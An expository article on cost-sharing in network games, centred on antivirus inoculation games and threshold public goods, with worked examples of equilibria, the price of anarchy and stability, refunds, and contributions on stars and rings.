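# Cost-sharing in network games: when players pay for one another's protection and how this changes the equilibria

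## Protection that benefits others, and three ways to share its cost

In a network game, the players are the nodes or users of a graph, which determines whose actions affect whom. The game involves cost-sharing when players can, or must, pay towards actions other than their own. Economists and computer scientists have studied which outcomes are stable under cost-sharing in games about computer viruses and epidemics, public goods, and network building.

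Ana, Ben and Cara each own a computer. Ben's is linked to both Ana's and Cara's, but Ana's and Cara's are not linked to each other. A virus will start on one of the three computers, each equally likely, and spread along the links to every computer it can reach that lacks antivirus software. An infection costs the computer's owner $90. The software costs $100 and stops the virus completely.

If nobody installs the software, the virus reaches all three machines wherever it starts, and each owner loses $90. Ben could cut the line in two by installing it. Ana would then lose $90 only if the virus started on her own machine, a one in three chance, so her expected loss would fall to $30, and so would Cara's. But Ben would be paying $100 to avoid a $90 loss, so he doesn't install it. The three owners lose $270 in total, while Ben's installing it would have reduced their expected total cost to $160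 ($100 for the software and two expected losses of $30).

This is a small instance of a game that Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy (2005) proposed as a model of virus containment. The economist Hal Varian had noticed the same thing in the antivirus market in 2000, according to *Information Security Economics*. A typical virus of the time used its host machines to attack the website of a company like Amazon or Microsoft. A consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from trashing her own hard disk, but she is less likely to spend it to prevent an attack on a rich company.

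### Equilibria and what they cost

A graph is a set of nodes and links between some pairs of them. Here the nodes are computers and the players are their owners. A strategy is a player's choice, here whether to install. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by switching while the others keep theirs. It is pure if every player picks one definite action. In the line of three computers, the only pure equilibrium is that nobody installs, because installing costs $100, which is more than any owner can lose.

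In a mixed Nash equilibrium, at least one player randomises. Suppose Ana and Ben are alone on the network and the software costs $60. If neither has it, each loses $90, so either would do better to install it. If one has it, the other faces an expected loss of only $45 and does better without it. There are therefore two pure equilibria, one in which only Ana installs and one in which only Ben does, and a mixed equilibrium in which each installs with probability two-thirds. In the mixed equilibrium, going without costs each owner $45 two-thirds of the time and $90 the rest. This averages $60, the price of the software, so neither gains by changing their probability of installing. Most work on shared costs concentrates on pure equilibria. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2008) justify this focus in *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents* on the practical ground that nobody building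 a large network can realistically choose its links at random.

An externality is an effect on other people that the person causing it neither pays for nor gets paid for. Ben's software would spare Ana and Cara $60 each, a positive externality of $120 that plays no part in his decision. Going without the software can also be seen as harming them. *Information Security Economics* credits Camp and Wolfram with comparing an insecure PC on the internet to a coal fire, whose owner does not bear the full cost of the smoke either. They proposed trading vulnerability credits as countries trade carbon credits.

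A public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, give an example with two people. Each unit of the good costs its buyer 5; the first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3. Neither buys, though each would come out 2 ahead if both did. Protection on a network is also a public good, but its benefits are uneven. According to Bouveret and Mandel (2020), in *Prophylaxis of Epidemic Spreading with Transient Dynamics*, each player's investment helps everyone connected to that player, by an amount that depends on how the two are connected. Ana gains $60 if Ben installs protection but only $30 if Cara does, because Ben's machine can still pass her the virus.

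Social cost is the sum of all the players' costs. Payments between players don't affect it, because if Ana pays Ben $20, her cost rises by $20 and his falls by $20. In the line of three, the social cost ranges from $160 when only Ben installs the software to $300 when everybody does, so too much protection is also wasteful. Collins (2011), in *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model*, points out that letting players pay for one another doesn't change the lowest possible social cost. The same machines need the same software whoever buys it. But letting players pay for one another can change whether the cheapest outcome is an equilibrium.

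Two ratios measure how far equilibria fall short of the lowest possible social cost. The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that minimum, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. The line of three has a single equilibrium, so both ratios equal 270/160, or about 1.69. In other games they can differ widely. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a network in which all players want to get from the same starting point to the same destination by one of two separate paths. One path costs 1 in total, and the other costs as much as the number of players. With ten players, it is an equilibrium for everyone to pay 1 towards the path that costs 10, because a player who switched would have to buy the cheaper path alone, also for 1. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to pay a tenth of the cost of the cheaper path. The price of anarchy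 is therefore 10 and the price of stability is 1.

Papers differ on which cost is the numerator in the second ratio, the price of stability. Collins divides the optimal cost by the cost of the best equilibrium, so a poor best equilibrium gives a number below 1. (He reports a value of exactly 1, which is the same under either definition.) Everywhere below, the equilibrium's cost is the numerator, so both ratios are at least 1 and larger values are worse.

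### Who sets the split, and when

The baseline is the own-pay game, in which each player can pay only for its own action. Ben's problem above is an example. Researchers still study richer versions, such as the game in *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (2025), where players buy links to one another and can also buy immunity from an attacker, but each can immunise only itself. There are three main ways to relax the own-pay restriction.

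**Free contributions.** Each player chooses how much to pay towards any action or link, and the action happens, or the link gets built, once the money covers its cost. The payers themselves decide the split, each separately, and they do so during play. Anshelevich and colleagues set up their connection game this way: players offer payments for individual links, and anyone may use a link whose offers reach its price, including players who gave nothing. Collins carried the idea over to antivirus software. A strategy in his game is a list of contributions, one for every computer on the network, and a computer gets the software exactly when the contributions to it reach the price. (Its owner has no veto.)

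In the line of three, Ana and Cara can now contribute $50 each for Ben's software. Ana's total cost is then $80, made up of her $50 contribution and an expected loss of $30. If she withdrew, the software would not be bought and she would lose $90, so she keeps contributing, and the same is true of Cara. Ben bears no cost. The cheapest outcome is now an equilibrium, so the price of stability drops to 1. The old equilibrium also remains, because if nobody else contributes, Ana would have to pay the full $100 and still expect to lose $30. That total of $130 is worse than the $90 she loses by doing nothing. The price of anarchy therefore stays at 1.69.

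Bouveret and Mandel make a similar comparison for epidemics. Their players spend money to make links less contagious. In their local game, a player can invest only in its own links, like a person cutting back on social contacts. In the global game, a player can invest in any link, like a country that belongs to a scheme for subsidising measures elsewhere.

**The cost-sharing rule can be fixed in advance.** Someone other than the players, typically the system's designer, commits to a formula before play begins. The players then choose only their actions, and the formula determines what each of them pays. The best-studied formula is the equal split, which Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues apply to network links in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. If three users share a link that costs 12, each pays 4, and if one of them reroutes, the other two pay 6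 each. They describe freely chosen contributions, by contrast, as a much more "unregulated" setting. *Achieving Coordination in Non-Cooperative Joint Replenishment Games* (2025) discusses a formula that charges users in proportion to weights. In *Who Pays for a Connected Public Good?* (2026), everybody benefits from the good but only the active participants share its cost.

Suppose a rule split the price of each installation equally between the owner and the owner's direct neighbours. Ben would then install, because he would pay a third of $100 to avoid a loss of $90. The main difference from a voluntary contribution is that Ana could not refuse to pay her third. The rule can also backfire, because it allows a second equilibrium in which Ana and Cara install and Ben, as the neighbour of both, pays $100 in total without getting the software himself. Installing it too would cost him another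 $33 and save him only $30. The social cost of this outcome is $230.

**Side payments promised before play.** A side payment is a transfer that one player commits to make to another if a stated action or outcome occurs. Jackson and Wilkie's version has two stages. First, all players simultaneously and publicly announce binding promises. Then they play the game, and each player gets their ordinary payoff plus whatever the others owe them, minus whatever they owe the others. The player who makes a promise therefore sets its size before anybody acts, and the recipient still decides whether to take the action. If Ana promises Ben $15 for installing, his net price is $85, he installs, and Ana's cost falls from $90 to $45. Ana would do even better if Cara made the promise instead. Jackson and Wilkie's everyday example is a donor to a public radio station who offers to match what other people give.

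The modeller also chooses whom players can promise to pay. *The Formation of Networks with Transfers among Players* (Jackson and Bloch, 2004) compares networks in which players can make transfers only to players they are directly linked to with networks in which they can also subsidise links between others.

### New outcomes and new deviations

The option to pay for one another's protection can leave players worse off, even though nobody has to use it. An extra option cannot hurt a single decision-maker. In a game, however, an outcome is an equilibrium only if no player gains by deviating from it. The new option makes new outcomes possible, but it also gives players new ways to deviate, which can rule out existing equilibria.

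Any equilibrium that the new option creates must be one in which somebody uses it, like the one in which Ana and Cara buy Ben's software. An outcome in which nobody uses the option was already possible before. If it was not an equilibrium then, some player could gain by deviating, and that deviation is still available. An old equilibrium can disappear only if some player gains by switching to the new option while everyone else carries on as before.

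Both things can happen at once. *More strategies, more Nash equilibria* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2005) presents a two-player game with two strategies, 0 and 2, and then adds a third, 1. Each cell lists the row player's gain, then the column player's.

| | 0 | 1 (new) | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | −1, −1 |
| **1 (new)** | 4, 0 | 4, 4 | 4, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Without strategy 1, there are two pure equilibria: both players choose 0 and get 1 each, or both choose 2 and get 3 each. A player who chooses strategy 1 gets 4 whatever the other does, which is always more than either alternative would give. Adding strategy 1 therefore replaces both equilibria with a single new one, in which both players choose 1 and get 4 each.

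This reasoning applies to free contributions because the larger game includes the own-pay game, since players can still choose to pay only for themselves. It does not apply to a fixed rule. Under the neighbours' rule above, every owner has the same two actions as before, but the costs of those actions change, so an old equilibrium can fail. For example, nobody installing is no longer an equilibrium, because Ben would now pay only a third of the price if he installed.

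When players can make promises before the game, a player can also deviate by changing its promise, which changes the game that everyone then plays. This can remove bad equilibria or good ones. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, the original game has one equilibrium worth 2 to each player and another worth 1 to each, and only the better one remains an equilibrium once promises are possible. In another example, the equilibrium with the highest total is worth 2 to each player, but one other outcome gives the first player 3 and the second nothing, and another does the reverse. Either player can use promises to steer play towards the outcome that gives it 3, so the outcome worth 2 to each is no longer an equilibrium.

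## One action, several payers: when contributions change the equilibria

Installing antivirus software is a single, indivisible action by Ben that benefits three people. The simplest way to see the effect of contributions is to consider one such action alone and ask when letting others pay for it changes the outcome.

Let one player, the owner, control an action that costs C. Its benefit to player i is b<sub>i</sub>, the loss that player avoids if the action happens, and everybody knows all the amounts. In the own-pay game, the owner acts if their benefit exceeds C. With free contributions, the action happens if the players' offers total at least C, and otherwise everyone keeps their money. The classification below is derived here from these rules and the definition of a pure equilibrium, not taken from a published paper. It ignores ties, such as a benefit exactly equal to the cost.

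Suppose first that the action happens. The payments must then total exactly C, because if they came to more, any contributor could pay slightly less and still get the action. No player i pays more than b<sub>i</sub>, the player's payment ceiling, because withdrawing would save the payment and lose only b<sub>i</sub>. Any set of payments that totals C and keeps every player at or below their ceiling is an equilibrium, since paying less would cancel the action and paying more would bring no further benefit. Such payments exist exactly when the benefits add up to at least C.

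If nobody else pays, a player who wants the action must cover all of C, and will do so only if their own benefit exceeds C. Inaction is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no player's benefit exceeds C.

With a cost of 10 and two players, there are four cases.

| Benefit to owner, other | Own-pay game | Free contributions | Payments when the action happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3 | Action | Action | Owner 7 to 10, other 0 to 3 |
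| 4, 11 | Inaction | Action | Owner 0 to 4, other 6 to 10 |
| 4, 7 | Inaction | Action or inaction | Owner 3 to 4, other 6 to 7 |
| 4, 5 | Inaction | Inaction | – |

Suppose an action costs 10 and is worth 12 to its owner and 3 to the other player. The owner acts even without contributions, so contributions can change only how the cost is split, and the other player may end up paying as much as 3 for a benefit they used to get for free. If the action is instead worth 4 to its owner and 11 to the other player, contributions stop inaction from being an equilibrium, because the other player would rather pay the full 10 than go without. The same holds whenever any player values the action at more than its cost, whoever owns it.

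With benefits of 4 and 7, the action becomes possible but not certain. The benefits total 11, so the two players can cover the cost of 10 together, but neither would pay it alone. The same is true of Ben's software, whose benefits total $210, because none of the three owners would pay the full $100 alone. With benefits of 4 and 5, the total is only 9, which is less than the cost, so no arrangement of payments will support the action.

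In all of these cases, contributions never raise the social cost of the best or the worst equilibrium. They remove inaction as an equilibrium only where some player gains more from the action than it costs, and they support the action as an equilibrium only where it is worth having. The option to pay for others can do the kind of damage described at the end of the last section only when more than one action is involved.

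### Why the benefits add up

Two players with benefits of 4 and 7 can together pay for an action that costs 10. Suppose the owner, whose benefit is 4, pays 3.50 and the other player pays 6.50. The payments total exactly 10, so each is pivotal, because the action is cancelled if either player withdraws theirs. Each player therefore compares their own payment with their entire benefit from the action, and each gains 0.50 by paying. Neither can gain by leaving the bill to the other, which is the usual worry about public goods.

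The same reasoning applies to a hundred neighbours who each gain 0.11. If each pays 0.10, they raise the required 10. This arrangement is an equilibrium because anyone who withheld 0.10 would lose 0.11, but any one of the hundred can make it fail by not paying.

This result depends on two features of the set-up. The action is all or nothing, so the players can't respond to a missing 0.10 by buying slightly less of it, as they could with a divisible good. The remaining payers also don't cover the shortfall, whereas they would under a rule that divides the bill again whenever someone leaves.

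### The contribution game with refunds

In the third and last case, the action and inaction are both equilibria. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, gave a reason to expect the action. In their game, a group decides whether to put up a streetlight. Everyone knows its cost and its value to each person. They simultaneously offer any amount they like. If the offers cover the cost, the light goes up and the collector keeps any excess. If they fall short, the collector returns the money.

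They prove that this game "fully implements the core", the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for its own members by acting alone. If the light is worth more in total than it costs, the core contains every outcome in which it goes up, the payments add up to the cost, and nobody pays more than their benefit. Anyone charged more than their benefit would do better by refusing to take part. If nobody is charged more than that, no group can do better alone, because it would have to pay the full cost of the light, and its members together already pay no more than that. If the light is worth less than it costs, the only core outcome is no light and no payments.

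Full implementation means that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the core outcomes. For benefits of 4 and 7, every split in the table is an equilibrium outcome, but inaction is not.

As Bagnoli and Lipman point out, this can't be true of every Nash equilibrium, since everyone offering nothing is one. Their theorem uses a narrower concept, undominated perfect equilibrium, which applies two tests in order.

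The first test removes dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does at least as well whatever the other players do, and better in at least one case. Offering your full benefit or more is dominated in this game, because you gain nothing even if the light goes up, while a slightly smaller offer would leave you with a gain if the light still went up.

The second test, trembling-hand perfection, requires each player's choice to remain the best one when the other players have a tiny probability of making a mistake. The choice needs to pass for only one pattern of mistakes, provided that pattern gives every remaining strategy some chance of being played by accident.

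The order of the tests matters. In Bagnoli and Lipman's example, two people each value a light at 0.6, and the light costs 1. Suppose both offer nothing, and by far the most likely mistake is to offer the full 1. Offering nothing is still best, because if the other person makes that mistake, the light goes up without your help. Offering nothing therefore passes the second test if that test is used alone, but only because of a mistake that makes little sense, since nobody who values the light at 0.6 has a reason to offer 1 for it.

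Once the first test has removed such offers, each person knows that the other will offer less than 0.6, even by accident. An offer of 0.4 or less can never complete the sum, while a slightly higher one might, so the second test rules out the low offers. This also rules out equilibria in which nobody acts, because if either person offered more than 0.4, the other could complete the sum for less than 0.6 and would do so. With benefits of 4 and 7, the same steps leave only offers above 3 from the owner and above 6 from the other player, and in every remaining equilibrium they raise exactly 10.

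For larger groups, the proof works by counting mistakes. Suppose the offers fall short of the cost. Let the player whose offer is furthest below their ceiling raise it by the second-largest such gap. Before the increase, the light could go up only if at least one other player offered too much by mistake. No single mistake by another player could add more than the increase, because the first test has removed all offers above the ceilings. The increase therefore replaces one mistake. When mistakes are very rare, needing one fewer makes the light vastly more likely to go up, and this outweighs the higher payment. So the original offers were not an equilibrium of the required kind.

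The theorem doesn't cover how the players settle on a split. If the owner offers 3.10 and the other player offers 6.20, both exceed the minimum the refinement requires, but together they raise only 9.30. This is not an equilibrium, since either of them could profitably make up the difference, but the players could easily end up there if they have only one try and can't talk beforehand.

### What refunds do

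The equilibria in which the action happens exist with or without refunds. When the offers total exactly C, no refund is due, and a player who withdraws only keeps their own money either way. Menezes, Monteiro and Temimi (1998), in *Discrete Public Goods with Incomplete Information*, compare the two versions for two players who each value a good at 1, when its cost is between 1 and 2. Refunds add only equilibria in which both players make positive offers and the good is still not provided. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, had found something similar for contributions of a fixed size: every pure equilibrium without refunds is also an equilibrium with refunds, but not the reverse.

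Refunds instead make inaction less stable. Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, explain this using strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates is worse off. Without refunds, inaction is strict because a lone contributor loses the money. It also survives both of Bagnoli and Lipman's tests, because a tiny chance that somebody else will contribute enough doesn't justify an almost certain loss. With refunds, a lone contributor who offers too little gets the money back, so even that tiny chance can make contributing worthwhile. Cadsby and Maynes found in laboratory experiments that refunds encouraged provision, particularly when the target was high, though Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, found only a small effect in a somewhat different game.

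Real fundraising gives some reason to doubt that refunds are enough. Lattimer and Zubrickas (2023), in *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence*, cite figures from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, where about 40% of campaigns succeeded and nearly half raised less than a fifth of their target. They attribute such failures to free riding and multiple equilibria. But some of the failed projects were presumably worth less to their backers than they cost, as in the fourth case, where failure is the right result.

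A stronger remedy is to pay contributors a bonus on top of the refund if the target is missed. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed this in 1998, calling it a "dominant assurance contract", as he recounts in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). A lone contributor makes a profit, so nobody contributing is no longer even an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

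*The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (Zubrickas, 2014) introduced a version in which the bonus is proportional to the contribution. Suppose the benefits are again 4 and 7, and the bonus is 10%. If the offers fall short of 10, either player can collect a larger bonus by offering slightly more, so no shortfall is stable. But the bonus also lowers the most each player will pay, because a player who reduces an offer just enough to stop the action now gets 10% of that offer. The owner will pay p only if 4 − p is at least 0.1p, so the owner's ceiling is 4/1.1, or about 3.64. The other player's ceiling is 7/1.1, or about 6.36. The ceilings add up to exactly 10, so only one split is left, and it is proportional to the benefits. A smaller bonus would leave a range of splits, and a larger one would push the sum of the ceilings below the cost and leave no pure equilibrium. Whoever sets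 the bonus therefore needs a good estimate of the total benefit.

### When players don't know the benefits or the cost

Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows what the action is worth to everyone else. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but note that a little uncertainty would leave the core equilibria nearly unchanged. With more uncertainty, players can no longer tell whether their payments are pivotal, so each has to weigh paying less against a higher chance that contributions fall short.

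The simplest example in the paper by Menezes and colleagues shows how much refunds can help. Two people each value a good at either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and neither knows the other's value. The good costs 1.50. With refunds, it is an equilibrium for each person to offer 0.75 if their value is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The good is then provided whenever both value it at 1, which is the only case where it is worth its cost. Without refunds, someone with a value of 1 who offered 0.75 would lose the money either way but get the good only half the time, for an expected loss of 0.25. The only pure equilibrium is that nobody contributes.

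Refunds help less when people's values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Menezes and colleagues find an equilibrium of the refund game in which people's offers rise with their values. If the cost is 1.20 and both people value the good at 0.70, each offers about 0.58. Together they raise 1.17, so the good isn't provided even though it is worth 1.40 to them. Across all values, this equilibrium provides the good in two-thirds of the cases in which it is worth its cost. In a simpler equilibrium, each person offers half the cost if their value is at least that high, and a short calculation gives a success rate of one half. Offering nothing is also still an equilibrium, and it is the only one without refunds.

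The problem gets worse as groups grow. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies yes-or-no decisions that every member of a group must accept, where each member's value is private and independent of the others'. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees to go ahead when doing so is efficient falls towards zero as membership increases. The hundred neighbours could each pay 0.10 only because they knew exactly what the others would pay.

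Uncertainty about the cost does similar damage even if the benefits are known. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, analyse a refund game in which the cost is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum. Each player's best offer is half the amount by which their own benefit exceeds the others' total expected offers, or zero if it doesn't. If the benefits are again 4 and 7, and the cost lies between 0 and 20, so that it still averages 10, the owner offers 0.33 and the other player offers 3.33. The action then happens only if it costs less than 3.67, which has a probability of about 18%, though it is worth doing up to a cost of 11, which has a probability of 55%. Players have less incentive to pay because cutting an offer slightly now makes the action only slightly less likely, instead of cancelling it.

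### Several linked actions

The argument so far covers only one action, even with full information. Bagnoli and Lipman use two streetlights to show what can go wrong with more than one. Each of two people values the first light at 1 and the second at 0.70. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.30, so the second is worth having because it adds 1.40 in benefits for an extra 1.30. The ceilings seem high enough when each light is considered separately, since each person could pay 0.50 towards the first and 0.65 towards the second.

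But if all the money goes into one pot, which buys as many lights as it can, no equilibrium provides both lights. When the pot holds 2.30, enough for both lights, at least one person has put in 1 or more. If that person takes 1 back, the remaining 1.30 still pays for the first light, partly with money the other person meant for the second. The person who takes the money back saves 1 and loses only the second light, which is worth 0.70 to them.

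Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for the lights in successive rounds and stopping as soon as a round falls short. This makes payments pivotal again, but it also changes what a player will pay. In another of their examples, each person values the first light at 0.80 and the second at 0.70, and the lights cost 1 and 1.10. One person may sensibly pay 1 for the first light if they expect to get the second for 0.45, because they then pay 1.45 in total for benefits of 1.50. Since a player may now sensibly pay more for a light than it is worth to them, ruling out inaction takes a stricter refinement, which removes dominated strategies repeatedly and then requires each choice to withstand every pattern of small mistakes.

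A player's alternatives can also lower the most she will pay for someone else's protection. When antivirus software costs $100, Ana will pay up to $60 for Ben's, because it cuts her expected loss from $90 to $30. If the price falls to $75, she can stop contributing to Ben's software and buy her own, which limits her total cost to $75. Since she would still expect to lose $30 if Ben were protected, she will now pay at most $45 towards his software. Its effect on her risk of infection hasn't changed.

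When actions are linked, a set of payments is stable only if no player can gain by withdrawing any combination of their payments and spending the money on any combination of alternatives. Comparing each payment with the benefit of the action it supports is therefore not enough to establish stability. In some instances of the connection game of Anshelevich and colleagues, no set of payments is stable.

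## The inoculation game: paying for oneself and paying for others

Installing antivirus software on one computer changes how much the software is worth on the others. Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy analyzed this as a game in *Inoculation Strategies for Victims of Viruses* (2005), where players can pay only for their own protection. Collins later extended the game to let players contribute freely to one another's protection.

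The rules are the same as for Ana, Ben and Cara, but the network can be any connected graph of n nodes. Inoculating (protecting) a node costs C, and each infected player loses L. The virus starts at each node with probability 1/n.

### When players can protect only themselves

Removing the protected nodes splits the graph into components, and the virus infects either all of a component or none of it. A player in a component of k nodes has a k/n chance of infection, so their expected loss is Lk/n. This equals the price of protection, C, when k = nC/L, a threshold usually written t. For Ana, Ben and Cara, t was 3 × 100/90, or about 3.33. No component of their network could be that large, so none of them installed the software.

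A set of protected nodes is a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Every component has at most t nodes. In a larger one, any player would rather pay C.
- A protected node that gave up its protection would land in a component of at least t nodes, counting itself. In a smaller one, it would be better off without protection.

The social cost follows from the same reasoning. Each of the k players in a component expects to lose Lk/n, so the component as a whole loses Lk²/n. With m protected nodes and components of sizes k<sub>1</sub>, k<sub>2</sub> and so on, the social cost is

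mC + (L/n)(k<sub>1</sub>² + k<sub>2</sub>² + …).

Because component sizes are squared, the total loss depends heavily on which nodes have protection. In a component of 101 nodes in a line, protecting the middle node reduces the sum of squares from 10,201 to 5,000, while protecting an end node reduces it only to 10,000. But in the own-pay game, the middle player has no more reason to buy protection than the end player, because each would avoid the same loss of 101L/n.

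Aspnes and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium always exists by letting dissatisfied players switch one at a time. They track the number of players in components larger than t minus the number in components of t or fewer. When someone in an oversized component buys protection, this difference falls by at least 1. It also falls by 1 when someone drops protection to join a component that stays below t, because one more player is in a small component. The difference can't start above n or go below −n, so the switching stops within 2n steps.

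The optimum, the outcome with the lowest total cost, usually has smaller components than an equilibrium allows. In a component of k nodes, protecting any one of them reduces the sum of squares by at least k² − (k − 1)², or 2k − 1, so it lowers the total cost if L(2k − 1)/n exceeds C. At the optimum, no component of two or more nodes is therefore larger than (t + 1)/2, about half the size that players would tolerate. Aspnes and colleagues show that finding the optimum is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly on every large network.

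### The price of anarchy

Any player can limit their cost to C by buying protection or to L by doing nothing, so no equilibrium costs more than n times the smaller of C and L. The optimum costs at least the smaller of the two, because either at least one node is protected, at a cost of C, or every player loses L. The price of anarchy is therefore at most n.

A star, which has one centre linked to n − 1 leaves and no other links, comes close to this limit. If C equals L, nobody buying protection is an equilibrium, with a total cost of nL. Protecting only the centre costs L and leaves each leaf with an expected loss of L/n, for a total of just under 2L. The price of anarchy is therefore slightly more than n/2. Chen, David and Kempe (2010), in *Better Vaccination Strategies for Better People*, note that the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum, can also be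 of order n.

The star does so badly because protecting its central node separates all the others. DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023), in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, prove a tighter bound for networks in which no node has more than Δ links. Protecting m nodes then creates at most mΔ components. The sum of their squared sizes is smallest when they are equal, so the infection losses are at least about Ln/(mΔ). Protecting more nodes reduces these losses but adds mC to the total cost. With C and L fixed, the best m is of order √(n/Δ), and the total cost is at least of that order. Since no equilibrium costs more than order n, the price of anarchy is at most of order √(nΔ).

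This bound is the best possible. The example that shows this starts with about 2√(n/Δ) hubs that have Δ links each, and replaces every link with a chain of about √(n/Δ) nodes. Protecting just the hubs costs on the order of √(n/Δ). But if C is at least L, nobody buying protection is also an equilibrium, at a cost of nL.

In some networks, there is much less to gain. DiCicco and colleagues show that the price of anarchy stays below a constant in large random networks with more than one link per node on average, because even in the optimum, a fixed share of the nodes must be protected or lost. Kumar, Rajaraman and colleagues find in *Existence Theorems and Approximation Algorithms for Generalized Network Security Games* that the price of anarchy is at most Δ + 1 if the virus can travel only one link from where it starts.

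Cheaper protection doesn't necessarily lower the ratio. In a star, or in any network where every node's position is equivalent, DiCicco and colleagues find a mixed equilibrium for every C between L/n and L. Every player randomises, so each must be indifferent between paying C and risking infection. Each player's expected cost is therefore C, and the social cost is nC. The mixed equilibrium in which Ana and Ben each expected to pay $60 is the smallest example.

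### Adding free contributions

In Collins's version of the game, let a<sub>ij</sub> be player i's contribution towards the protection of node j, which may be the player's own. Player i's cost is

a<sub>i1</sub> + a<sub>i2</sub> + … + a<sub>in</sub> + Lk<sub>i</sub>/n,

where k<sub>i</sub> is the size of the player's component, or zero if the player has protection. (Collins's printed formula has a slip in the index: it adds up the contributions over the payers, not over the nodes they pay for.)

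In a star with 100 nodes, where L is 1 and C is 5, protection costs five times as much as an infection, so nobody buys it in the own-pay game and the social cost is 100. With contributions, all 100 players can pay 0.05 each to protect the centre. Each leaf then has a total cost of 0.06, its payment plus an expected loss of 0.01. The social cost is 5.99, the lowest possible. If a leaf withheld its 0.05, the centre would lose its protection and the leaf would lose 1 for certain.

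These payments are far below the players' payment ceilings of 0.99 for each leaf and 1 for the centre. The ceilings add up to 99.01, so contributions could cover the cost of protecting the centre at any price up to that total.

It is still an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a lone contributor would have to spend 5 to save at most 1. The price of stability falls from about 16.7 to 1, while the price of anarchy remains 16.7.

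Contributions improve the best equilibrium of this star only because protection costs more than an infection. Suppose L rises to 10 and C is still 5. The centre will now buy its own protection to avoid a certain loss of 10, and the social cost will be 14.9, which is optimal even without contributions. *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship* (Meier, Pignolet and colleagues, 2011) describes the star's other pure equilibria when C is no greater than L. In one of them, the centre and 49 leaves go without protection, and the other 50 leaves buy their own. Every player's cost is 5, and the social cost is 500. Contributions don't remove this equilibrium either. A leaf that paid 5 to protect the centre would still have an expected loss of 0.10, so it would be slightly worse off.

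### Who pays, and how little protection can achieve

Collins gives four conditions that every pure equilibrium of the contribution game must meet:

1. No player pays more than C in total. Anyone who did could buy their own protection and stop paying for everything else.
2. The contributions to each node add up to either zero or exactly C. With any other total, a contributor could pay less without changing whether the node gets protection.
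3. No component has more than t nodes, just as in the own-pay game.
4. Players pay nothing for a node whose protection doesn't reduce their own risk.

Under the fourth condition, which Collins calls "locality", an unprotected player pays only for protected nodes on the edge of their own component. A protected player pays for no one else, because their own risk is already zero. In the star, the centre therefore contributes only to its own protection.

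These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a player might still gain by withdrawing several payments at once.

Locality also limits how little a node's protection can achieve. Suppose a protected node borders components that contain s nodes in total. Without its protection, they would all merge with it into one component of s + 1 nodes. The protected player will pay at most L(s + 1)/n to prevent this. Each of the s other players will pay at most Ls/n, because their component can't grow by more than s nodes. All the ceilings together therefore come to at most

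(L/n)(s² + s + 1),

which is no more than (L/n)(s + 1)². They must add up to at least C, so (s + 1)² must be at least nC/L, the threshold t.

The component that would reopen if the node lost its protection therefore has at least √t nodes. (Collins states a slightly weaker bound, √t − 1.) In the own-pay game, the minimum is t nodes. If t is 2,500, a node in the own-pay game keeps its protection only if losing it would reopen a component of at least 2,500 nodes. With contributions, a node might keep its protection even if that component has only 50.

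### Two hundred protected nodes instead of seven

Collins uses a cycle, or ring, to show how much difference this can make. If the ring has 10,000 nodes, C is 1 and L is 4, then t is 2,500.

In the own-pay game, a protected node keeps its protection only if the two components beside it together contain at least 2,499 nodes. Adding up this requirement around the ring, which counts each component twice, shows that at most 7 nodes can be protected in equilibrium. The best pure equilibrium has 7 evenly spaced protected nodes, and the worst has only 4.

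| Outcome on the ring | Protected nodes | Nodes per component | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst pure own-pay equilibrium | 4 | about 2,499 | about 9,996 |
| Best pure own-pay equilibrium | 7 | about 1,428 | about 5,713 |
| Optimum, an equilibrium with contributions | 200 | 49 | about 392 |
| Over-protected equilibrium with contributions | 277 | about 35 | about 414 |

In the optimum, every fiftieth node is protected. In Collins's equilibrium, each player contributes to the nearest protected node, so 50 players, including the protected one, pay 0.02 each. An unprotected player also has an expected loss of 0.0196, for a total cost of 0.0396. If that player stopped paying, the node would lose its protection and join the components of 49 on either side into one of 99. The player's expected loss would then be 0.0396, so unprotected players are indifferent between paying and not paying.

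This is still an equilibrium, but even a slight rise in the price would lead players to withdraw. Collins fixes this by protecting slightly fewer nodes. With 196 protected nodes, most groups have 51 players who each pay about 0.0196, and anyone who withdrew would raise their expected loss by at least 0.0204. Everyone now strictly prefers to pay, and the social cost rises by less than 0.1.

Another remedy keeps all 200 protected nodes. Every unprotected player benefits from the protected nodes at both ends of their component, but in Collins's arrangement each pays for only one. If unprotected players contribute to both, each protected node has 99 payers, who need to give only about 0.0101 each. Withdrawing one payment would still add 0.02 to an unprotected player's expected loss, and withdrawing both would add 0.04.

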